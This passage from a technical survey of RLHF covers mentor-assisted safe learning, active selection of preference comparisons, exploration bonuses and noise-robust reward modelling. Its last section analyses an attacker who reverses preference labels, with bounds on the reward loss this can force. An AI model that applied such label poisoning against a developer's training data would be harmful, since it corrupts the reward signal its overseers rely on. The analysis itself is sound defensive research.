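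With both assumptions, the algorithm keeps weights on the candidate policies and updates them when the mentor answers. It asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action and there is no earlier situation close enough to the current one in which the mentor took that action. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each mistake.

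If s numbers describe each situation, the average regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2s+1)), and the average number of questions is at most of order T^((4s+1)/(4s+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. The table gives the values of these formulas for a million rounds (T = 1,000,000).

| Numbers per situation (s) | Extra chance of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
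| 3 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

Both figures fall towards zero as T grows, but very slowly when s is large. A language model represents a prompt with thousands of numbers, so the bounds would guarantee almost nothing for any realistic number of rounds. The algorithm might still do well if a few of those numbers accounted for most of the risk.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that combines pessimism with asking for help. The agent assigns probabilities to a countable set of models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and plans for the worst case among them.

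To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to its current beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate by more than a random amount, or if that estimate is zero.

The guarantees require that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers, and that observed rewards always exceed some positive level. The probability that the agent asks the mentor then falls to zero over time, and the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. For any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. Designers don't have to describe the event in advance, which helps with failures that nobody has thought of.

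Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how many questions the agent asks before the probability falls, and the calculations are intractable in general. Greater pessimism also lowers the value the agent expects from its own plans, which makes it more likely to ask. Both methods measure safety against the mentor, so a mentor who makes dangerous choices would weaken the protection however often the learner asked.

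## How much does choosing the comparisons save?

Many comparisons teach a reward model almost nothing, because the two responses are nearly identical or earlier labels already settle which is better. In active selection, the learner chooses which pairs people compare, so that fewer labels go to such pairs. Published estimates of the saving range from almost nothing to more than 90% of the labels.

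The saving depends on how informative a random pair would have been. If one random pair in five is informative and the rest are useless, a perfect rule for choosing pairs needs a fifth as many labels as random selection. If nearly all random pairs are equally informative, even a perfect rule saves very few labels.

### What each rule looks for

Most rules for choosing comparisons use an estimate of each pair's reward gap and its standard error, s. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, whose outcome is hardest to predict.

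Optimal design is a branch of statistics that can be used to choose labels that would improve the parameter estimates. G-optimal design is used to narrow the widest confidence interval, so it favours pairs with wide intervals. D-optimal design is used to shrink the whole set of plausible parameters, and it favours pairs with a large p(1 − p)s², where p is the predicted chance that one response wins.

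Other rules combine the gap with its uncertainty. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) defines a pair's "remaining uncertainty" as half the width of the gap's confidence interval minus the size of the estimated gap. If this is positive, the interval includes zero and it isn't yet clear which response is better. A learner with an ensemble of reward models can instead pick the pair whose predicted outcome varies most between the models.

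Optimistic rules also favour responses that might be very good. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) presents an algorithm called GINOP. For each pair of responses, GINOP adds both estimated scores to the width of the interval for their gap, then picks the pair with the largest total.

Suppose the learner has to pick one of three pairs, and the weaker response in each has an estimated score of zero. The table uses 95% intervals.

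| Rule | Close pair | Unsettled pair | Lopsided pair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap (standard error) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.85 (0.6) | 4.0 (1.5) | |
| Smallest gap | 0.1 | 0.85 | 4.0 | Close |
| Widest interval | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | Lopsided |
| Largest p(1 − p)s² | 0.0025 | 0.076 | 0.040 | Unsettled |
| Most remaining uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.33 | −1.06 | Unsettled |
| Most varied prediction (standard deviation) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Unsettled |
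| Optimism (GINOP) | 0.5 | 3.2 | 9.9 | Lopsided |

Uncertainty sampling makes a poor choice here by picking the close pair. A standard error of 0.1 means that pair already has about 400 labels, and if the estimate stayed at 0.1, it would take about 1,100 more labels to show which response is better. The unsettled pair would need about 12. The widest-interval rule also does badly, because it picks the lopsided pair, whose winner is already clear.

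GINOP picks the lopsided pair because its better response looks excellent. If the responses in the close pair had scores of 5.1 and 5.0, GINOP would pick that pair instead. The other rules in the table would make the same choices, because they don't depend on how good the responses are.

Double Thompson sampling also favours good responses. The learner draws two plausible reward functions at random and picks the best response under each, and people compare the two responses. The method suits a developer who mainly wants a good policy, while optimal design suits one who also needs accurate scores for poor responses.

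### Guarantees for ranking every pair

Zhao and Jun study how to rank every pair in a fixed pool correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. In their simple example, d pairs have nothing in common, so a label on one gives no information about the others. One pair has a gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs about d/ε² labels because it spreads them almost evenly across the pairs. A greedy rule that always picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty needs about d + 1/ε², because it stops choosing each easy pair once the winner is clear. With d = 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the greedy rule needs about 200 labels and the widest-interval rule about 10,000. If all 100 gaps were 0.1, both rules would need about 10,000.

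For pairs that share features, Zhao and Jun propose a more elaborate algorithm and measure the problem's difficulty by a number ρ*. For any way of spreading the labels over the pool, each pair has a ratio of the variance of its estimated gap, per label, to the square of its true gap. The number ρ* is the largest of these ratios when the labels are spread to make that largest ratio as small as possible. The main term in the number of labels their algorithm needs is ρ* times some logarithms.

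They also prove that any method with this reliability needs at least 8κρ* · ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where κ is the information in a label on the pair with the largest gap in the pool. The factor 8κ is 0.84 if the largest gap is 2, but only 0.05 if it is 5. The bounds are therefore close when no pair in the pool has a large gap.

The algorithm is impractical as stated. Before it chooses any pairs, it collects warm-up labels to roughly estimate the gaps. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives more than 6 million warm-up labels. People must also relabel all the chosen pairs at the end, because the confidence interval in the proof is valid only for labels that didn't influence the choice of pairs. In their simulation of a problem this size, Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels and no relabelling.

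The greedy rule is easier to use. Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's existing dataset of human comparisons of chatbot responses, with fixed features from a small language model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained using five alternatives, including random choice. When the reward models were used to choose among eight new responses, two larger reward models used as judges also rated the greedy rule's results higher on average, though some confidence intervals included zero.

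Uncertainty sampling started slowly on the human data but nearly caught up. In the simulation it did much worse than every other method, including random choice. It used most of its labels on hard pairs that all differed in the same way, so the labels gave little information about the other features.

Trying to rank every pair correctly can waste labels. Once the ranking of the unsettled pair in the table is clear, the greedy rule moves on to the close pair, where a mistake would reduce reward by only 0.1.

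### Guarantees for finding good responses

For a learner that wants high reward while it learns, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a bound on GINOP's regret over T rounds. When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the regret is at most of order

d√T + κ′d³,

ignoring logarithms. Here κ′ is one divided by the smallest amount of information that a label could carry. The first term matches a known lower bound, and it is the same rate that a learner could achieve with numerical scores. In the bounds for several earlier algorithms, κ′ multiplies the first term as well.

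Like Chen and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP avoids this by comparing closely matched responses. As GINOP improves, both responses in a pair get closer to the best possible response.

The second term is still very large when some pairs could be lopsided. With 10 features and gaps of up to 10, κ′ is about 22,000 and, ignoring constants, the second term exceeds the first for about 5 trillion rounds. With gaps of up to 2, that falls to about 900,000 rounds. But GINOP did well in simulations with 30 options and only 2,000 rounds. Its regret, averaged over 20 trials, was lower than that of most rival algorithms and similar to that of the best rival.

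In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) extend optimism to neural networks. Their learner takes the response with the highest predicted score and pairs it with the response that has the highest upper limit on its lead over the first. They prove that the average regret per round falls towards zero if the network is wide enough and the problem isn't too complex. They tested the method on synthetic data.

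### Exploration bonuses for language models

Calculating confidence intervals for a language model takes a lot of compute, so many methods instead encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the training objective. A common bonus, used in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, is the highest value that any policy could achieve under the fitted reward.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus may have no effect under a KL penalty. Any reward function can be written as

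r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x),

where π is the best policy for that reward and Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so comparisons can't reveal the second term. But the bonus is just the average of that term. The reward model can therefore increase the bonus by raising every response's score equally, which leaves the policy unchanged.

The proof relies on Z(x) being free to vary. If a developer fixes it, for example by requiring some set of responses to have an average score of zero, the bonus can affect the policy again. Li, Oh and Li instead change the bonus so that it favours responses the reference policy rarely produces, and their version generally did better than training without a bonus.

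Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a larger bonus to pairs whose features differ from those of past comparisons. They prove that the part of the regret due to exploration is of order d√T in general, and √(dT/γ) if each new comparison is expected to cover every direction among the features to a degree of at least γ. (Both bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the weights.)

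The second bound can't give a better rate under their own assumptions, although they present it as one that can be tighter. The feature differences have length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d and √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

In the experiments, a reward model supplied the labels for three rounds of training of an 8-billion-parameter language model. On general prompts, the final win rate was 92.8% with the bonus and 91.2% with ordinary online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a different judge, the score was 41.6 with the bonus and 36.1 with ordinary online DPO. The reported spreads were about half a point, so the gains are probably real, but most were small.

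### The Google DeepMind experiment

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, and collected one comparison per prompt in batches of 64. They compared four algorithms:

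- **Offline RLHF** draws all the responses from the initial policy, fits a reward model to all the labels, and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** retrains both models from their starting points after every 400 batches (25,600 labels), then draws new responses from the latest policy.
- **Online RLHF** adjusts both models after every batch. For each prompt, it draws sixteen responses from the current policy and asks about two of them at random.
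- **Information-directed exploration** does the same, but uses an ensemble to choose which two responses to ask about.

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks, called heads, which share one language model and add less than 5% to its size. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. Each head predicts the outcome of every pair, and the learner selects the pair whose predicted probabilities vary most across the heads for human judgement. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero, so the learner avoids such pairs.

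In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

The researchers measured each policy's win rate against the initial policy on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000.

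### Why online training collapsed

To get this result, the researchers had to solve a common problem with online RLHF, in which the policy improves for a while and then suddenly gets much worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoids or delays the collapse, but both gave lower win rates.

The policy learns from pairs of responses. If the reward model predicts that Y beats Y′ with probability p, the update pushes the log-probability of Y up or down in proportion to p − ½. Each pair appears in both orders, so with p = 0.7 the pushes are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. The researchers' remedy was to add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every push. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change the pushes to +0.25 and −0.15.

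The paper doesn't explain why this works. A plausible reason is that when the policy produces responses for comparison, it chooses each word or part of a word from its five most probable options. Making a losing response less probable can shift probability to options outside those five. Those options never appear in the samples, so no later update corrects the shift. Slightly raising the probability of everything the policy samples would counteract it.

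### How much of the gain comes from selection?

The tenfold gain combines the effects of online training and active selection. Isolating the effect of selection requires comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF, which uses random pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot both methods and describe the gain from each change as enormous, but they quantify only the combined saving. Offline RLHF is also a weak baseline, because all its labels are for responses from the initial policy.

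The labels came from a simulator instead of people. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers argue that its choices are more complex than anything the 9-billion-parameter policy could produce, so the results are more likely to carry over to people. The argument about complexity is reasonable, but the simulator doesn't reproduce the errors people make when they are tired or misread a long answer.

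The same simulator calculated the win rates. If a policy learned to exploit one of the simulator's mistakes, its win rate would rise even if people liked its responses less. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm learns the simulator's preferences quickly, but it is less clear how quickly the algorithm would learn a person's.

The paper doesn't mention repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so we can't tell how much the saving would vary between runs. The researchers developed all four algorithms by trial and error, and uneven tuning could also have affected the comparison.

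The paper also projects that the gain would reach 1,000-fold at a million labels. To get this figure, the researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the results for each method, where n is the number of labels. They then estimated that offline RLHF would need a billion labels to match information-directed exploration with a million. This extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 training prompts.

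The projection is very sensitive to b, which sets how quickly each method improves. If 20,000 labels with information-directed exploration match 200,000 with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. The table shows the projected gain for other ratios of b.

| Ratio of the two values of b | Labels offline RLHF would need | Projected gain at a million labels |
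|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 times |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 times |

The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this would require the policy's lead over the initial policy to grow without limit on nearly every prompt. If either win rate levels off below 100%, the projection fails.

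Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active exploration found gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. In one of those studies, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged. Double Thompson sampling with an ensemble-like network worked best and needed far fewer labels than passive sampling. The team found that both the uncertainty estimate and the selection rule were critical.

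None of the experiments described so far in this section collected new human judgements of the pairs that an algorithm selected. The labels came from simulators, reward models or program tests, or already existed in a dataset.

### How selection can go wrong

A learner that chooses its own data can preserve its early mistakes, as in bandit problems. Zhang, Tang and colleagues warn that if sparse feedback makes a type of response look poor, the policy may quickly stop producing it.

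An ensemble can't fully prevent this, because it chooses only among responses that the policy produces. In the earlier example with a weak KL penalty, after the three misleading labels, A would appear among sixteen responses for only about one in 7,500 prompts. The penalty in the Google DeepMind experiment gives less protection than a penalty towards a fixed reference policy, because it kept the policy near a moving average of its own recent versions. As the policy moved away from A, that average would gradually move away too.

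The heads can also make the same mistake. They share one language model and learn from the same labels, so a run of misleading labels could lead all of them to predict that B is better. The variance would then be low, and the learner would select other pairs for labelling.

Another risk is that the questions that are most informative in theory may be the hardest for people to answer. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that choosing questions only for their informativeness can produce unnatural ones, such as a choice between a very bad behaviour and an irrelevant one. Maximising the expected information from a person's answer tends to produce easier questions than aiming to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, because the learner gains more information from an answer when the person is sure of it.

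Confusing questions can cancel out the saving. Suppose that people who understand a pair choose A 70% of the time, but the pair is so confusing that 40% of people guess. The overall share choosing A falls to 62%. Even if the learner knew how many people were guessing, it would need about three times as many labels to estimate the true preference equally well, which would offset a threefold saving from selection. If the learner didn't know about the guessing, it would estimate a reward gap of 0.49 instead of 0.85, however many labels it collected.

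Selecting many pairs at once can also waste labels. If a learner picks the 64 most uncertain pairs in a large pool, the labels for many of them may provide nearly the same information. Asghari and colleagues largely avoided this by asking about one pair for each prompt, but their algorithm therefore couldn't skip uninformative prompts.

### Does it reliably beat random choice?

The clearest negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which found that active selection gave little or no benefit over random sampling in online DPO with modern language models. Results were similar with several judges, including GPT-5. The paper suggests this is because the current policy already produces a rich set of responses to compare, and because the model has already learned in pretraining much of what it would learn from the labels.

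The experiments tested only one strategy, which selected the prompts with the highest entropy and then filtered pairs by the difference between their rewards. Entropy is high whenever an outcome is hard to predict, even if more labels wouldn't help. The ensemble rule from Google DeepMind is designed to avoid such cases, and it was part of an algorithm with a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues found that methods without one weren't competitive. The two papers could therefore both be right about the methods they tested. The negative result comes from small language models, so it may not hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

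Noise makes it harder for any selection rule to do better than random selection. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes its own selection method, predicts that different active methods will perform about equally well on very noisy datasets. It also found that different language models need different data to perform well. A developer who selects comparisons for one model may therefore lose some of the saving when reusing them to train its successor, whereas a random sample doesn't favour either model.

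## What if some judgements are wrong or the judges disagree?

Collecting more labels evens out chance variation in honest labels, but it doesn't fix every fault in the data. The table shows four kinds of fault applied to the running example, in which people choose A over B 70% of the time.

| Fault | Effect on the running example | Do more labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a known rate of 20% | A wins 62% of labels | Yes, but each label is worth less |
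| Flips that depend on the example | A wins 62% of labels, for unknown reasons | Only with some clean labels or a correct model of the mistakes |
| An attacker reverses 20% of all labels | A and B tie | No |
| A shared bias, or real disagreement | The labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing | No |

### Correcting for random flips

Suppose a faulty form reverses each label with probability q, regardless of the responses. If people choose A with probability p, the recorded label is A with probability q + (1 − 2q)p. In the running example, q = 20% makes this 62%, the same as when 40% of people guessed. An ordinary fit therefore again gives a gap of 0.49 instead of 0.85.

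A developer who knows q can correct the loss. Let ℓ_A and ℓ_B be the logistic losses for a label that favours A and one that favours B. We want replacement losses, L_A and L_B, that match the original losses once we average over the possible flips:

(1 − q)L_A + qL_B = ℓ_A

(1 − q)L_B + qL_A = ℓ_B

Solving the two equations gives

L_A = [(1 − q)ℓ_A − qℓ_B] / (1 − 2q),

and the same formula with A and B exchanged gives L_B. In the gradient step, the correction replaces the labels 1 and 0 with more extreme numbers. At a flip rate of 20% they become 1.33 and −0.33, and at 40% they become 3 and −2. These exaggerated votes have the right average but a much larger variance, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels.

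| Flip rate | Labels that favour A | Gap without correction | 1/(1 − 2q)² | Extra labels in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 2.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 6.3 times | 7.3 times |
| 40% | 54% | 0.16 | 25 times | 30 times |

The simple formula is exact for tied responses and too low for all others. When 99% of people choose the better response in a pair, flipping 20% of the labels multiplies the number needed to estimate the gap by 46.

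The corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus qg/(1 − 2q), where g is the fitted gap in favour of the preferred response, so it has the drawback of falling without limit as the gap grows. When all the labels on a pair agree, training therefore pushes the gap upwards even more strongly than it would with the ordinary loss.

A safer method leaves the labels alone and builds the flips into the predicted probability, which gives the loss −ln[q + (1 − 2q)p] for a label that favours A. At a flip rate of 20%, no single label can cost more than 1.61. (Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which is the same as a 5% flip rate.)

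With unlimited data, the corrected loss and the likelihood method find the same gap, but the corrected loss gives surprising labels more weight than the ordinary loss does, while the likelihood method gives them much less. Suppose the model gives A a 1% chance of being preferred and a label favours A. The gradient on the gap has size 0.99 under the ordinary loss, 1.32 under the corrected loss and 0.03 under the likelihood method. The likelihood method is therefore better when the surprising label is a mistake, but much slower to correct the model when the model is wrong.

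### Losses that don't need the flip rate

As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, most still favour the better response. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to avoid estimating the flip rate.

Let z be the fitted gap in favour of the response that a label prefers. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. Random flips then change the average loss to

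(1 − q)ℓ(z) + qℓ(−z) = (1 − 2q)ℓ(z) + qK.

A loss is symmetric if its values at z and −z add up to the same constant for every z, where z is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. If every judgement has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the flips shrink every reward function's expected symmetric loss by the same factor and add the same amount. The reward function that was best on clean labels is therefore still best on flipped ones. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, but the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), is, and it never exceeds 1.

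Symmetric losses recover the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. In the running example, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best gap is infinite even though 30% of people chose B. It would also be infinite if the split were 51 to 49. In practice training stops before that, so the gap partly depends on how long training lasted. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward function with the right order is enough for the trained policy to improve on the reference policy, but this doesn't guarantee a policy close to the best one.

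They also show that mistakes don't have to be equally common in both directions. Suppose judges make no mistakes when the better response comes first and choose wrongly half the time when it comes second. If the better response comes first in 80% of pairs, the effect on training is the same as flipping 10% of the judgements at random, because the reward model ignores the order. This equivalence doesn't hold for mistakes that depend on what the responses say.

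The team tested the losses on 10,000 generated comparisons of handwritten digits, where larger digits earned larger rewards, and trained for 100 passes. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model for one pass on 20,000 comparisons from either Anthropic's HH dataset or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged the model's responses against reference responses. The table includes rDPO, a version of DPO that uses the corrected loss and was given the true flip rate.

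| Test and method | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic loss (accuracy) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Digits, sigmoid loss (accuracy) | 91.2% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| HH, DPO (win rate) | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| HH, rDPO (win rate) | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| HH, sigmoid loss (win rate) | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO (win rate) | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
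| UltraFeedback, rDPO (win rate) | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid loss (win rate) | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

rDPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even when given the exact flip rate. This fits the theory, because the correction restores the size of the gaps but not the information lost to the flips. The sigmoid loss did better, but on UltraFeedback it was already 3.0 points ahead of DPO without added flips. Its lead at 40% flips was 5.2 points, so resistance to the added flips explains less than half of it. Flips hurt the logistic loss far more on the digits than they hurt DPO on text, probably because 100 passes let the network memorise wrong labels.

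The flip rate matters more when a reward model has to add gaps together. Suppose people have compared X with C, Y with D, and D with C, but never X with Y. X leads C by 5, Y leads D by 2, and D leads C by 2, so X is better than Y by 1. If 20% of the labels are flipped, an uncorrected fit shrinks the gap of 5 to 1.36 and each gap of 2 to 0.99. Y then appears better than X by 0.61, and more labels on the same pairs only make this wrong result more certain. Symmetric losses wouldn't help here either, because they don't preserve the sizes of the gaps. Nishimori and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

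### How much damage does random noise do?

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain why moderate noise often does little harm. They consider prompts whose internal features cluster around two directions, with the two clusters calling for opposite answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model misjudges only a tiny share of new prompts as long as the flip rate is below about

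½ − c · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(ln N / N),

where N is the number of labels, c is a constant, and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. With c and γ both set to 1 for illustration, 1,000 labels could tolerate a flip rate of 25%, and 100,000 could tolerate 47%. When the clusters overlap, the model needs many more labels to keep its error low. The theorem covers DPO and several related methods early in training, but real preferences rarely divide into two clean groups.

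In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong labels harm reward models trained on real human labels. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, in which people rate the difference between two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They then replaced some labels with random levels and tested the models on the RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks.

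| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

A random level points in the right direction about as often as in the wrong one, so replacing 50% of the labels with random levels weakens the signal as much as flipping 25% of them. By the earlier formula, this cuts the value of the data to a quarter, and replacing 75% cuts it to a sixteenth. The RewardBench average fell by only 0.086 with 50% replaced and 0.121 with 75% replaced. Two older loss functions reached only 0.757 and 0.722 on the clean labels, so the choice of loss mattered as much as randomizing half or three quarters of the labels.

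When the researchers instead moved labels up or down by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. It was lowest with 75% of labels moved and highest with 100%, which suggests that scores vary by a few points between training runs for other reasons. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels could therefore be partly chance.

### When mistakes depend on the example

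In practice, nobody knows the flip rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. If SHP's figure were a random flip rate, the dataset would need about 500 times as many labels to make up for it. But a flagged label isn't necessarily a mistake. In the running example, 30% of honest labels favour B, and a program that predicted A would win could flag them all.

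Mistakes are also more common on some pairs than on others. Most people notice when a response ignores an explicit instruction, but many could misread a subtle error in a long proof. If 62% of the labels on a pair favour A, several explanations fit equally well:

| Flip rate for this pair | People who really prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 80% | 30% |

More labels would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. If all pairs had the same flip rate, the clearest pairs would reveal it. For example, if even obviously better responses win at most 80% of their labels, the flip rate must be about 20%. But if each pair can have its own flip rate, every new pair adds another unknown, so noisy labels alone can't determine the rates.

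A few clean labels, perhaps from experts who check their answers carefully, can break the deadlock. If the clean share for A is p and the noisy share is s, then the flip rate is

q = (p − s) / (2p − 1).

With p = 0.70 and s = 0.62, the rate q is 20%. Estimating p from 100 clean labels gives q a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A developer with 100 clean labels on a pair has little need for the noisy ones, so the method is useful only if the rates learned from checked examples also apply to similar unchecked examples.

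Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, put this idea into practice for judgements of single responses. Their method has three steps:

1. A small network predicts two error rates for each response, one for good responses that judges mark as bad and one for bad responses that judges mark as good.
2. Training adjusts those rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar responses. Optimal transport, a way of measuring how much it would cost to turn one set of points into another, provides the measure of resemblance.
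3. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a version of the corrected loss that uses each response's own error rates.

The team kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between responses. They scored each method by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
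| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The best rival method that used no clean labels achieved most of the gain over training without correction, so clean labels helped, but less than the theory might suggest. That method must have relied on regularities in the noise, such as similar responses having similar labels. CleanRM's lead also depends on the measure, because its average absolute error was larger than that of several rivals.

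The evidence is also limited because Pan and colleagues simulated the noise with a rule based on a reward model's predictions, and real mistakes may be harder to predict. Their main comparison also doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean labels, which would show how much the noisy labels contributed. Error rates should be easier to estimate when judges choose between two responses, because the order of the responses is arbitrary and a single error rate per pair is enough. Pan and colleagues leave that extension to later work.

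A developer without clean labels can instead assume that the mistakes follow a particular pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) model the probability that a pair's label is flipped as a logistic function of features such as the length of the responses and how predictable their wording is. They fit this function together with the policy. They prove that if the flip model is accurate, unlimited noisy data lead to the same policy as clean data.

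In the main experiment, a language model with 1 billion parameters learned from UltraFeedback comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. Trained with the new method, it ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for rDPO. With no added flips, the new method scored 73.1%, so the flips lowered its accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

This near-complete recovery was possible because the flips followed a rule. A simulated noise model flipped a pair's label whenever the computed flip probability exceeded 80%, and the learner's flip model used length, one of the features that determined this probability. The learner could therefore identify many flipped labels and reverse them. It would have recovered much less if the same share of labels had been flipped at random.

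The flip model also cannot represent a judge who always favours the longer answer. It uses the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, but neither value shows which response is longer. It can still represent a judge who makes more mistakes on long answers.

### Labels from an attacker

In the running example, where A gets 70% of the votes, randomly flipping 20% of the labels still leaves A with 62%, because some votes for B flip too. An attacker can do more damage by reversing only votes for A. Reversing 20% of all labels this way produces a tie, and reversing 25% makes B the winner. A larger dataset doesn't help if the attacker controls the same share of it.

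Suppose a developer with unlimited data has to pick one of two responses, and an attacker can change a share ε of the labels. We can calculate how much reward the attacker can make the developer lose.

- **Upper bound.** The majority is wrong only if at most a share ½ + ε of people prefer the better response. The loss is therefore at most ln[(½ + ε)/(½ − ε)], or about 4ε when ε is small.
- **Lower bound.** Suppose a share ½ + ε of people prefer A in one problem and B in another. The attacker can make both look like exact ties. Any rule must then pick the worse response at least half the time in one of the two problems, for an average loss of at least half the upper bound.

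| Labels the attacker controls | Loss no rule can avoid in the worst case | Largest loss from majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.85 |

These figures assume that the attacker's share is the same on every pair. If only 1% of a dataset concerns a particular pair, an attacker who targets that pair can create a tie by changing 0.2% of the dataset. In the earlier counterexample with four responses, a single label among 10,001 determined the outcome. Poor coverage therefore makes a reward model more vulnerable to attackers as well as to chance.

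*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to full policies. It combines a robust estimate of the reward with pessimism. Its guarantees depend on how well the data cover good policies, and they include a loss that depends on the share of corrupted data and doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

For a learner that chooses its own comparisons, Di, He and Gu (2024) prove a similar result in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. If an attacker reverses C labels over T rounds and the reward has d features, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

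d√T + dC,

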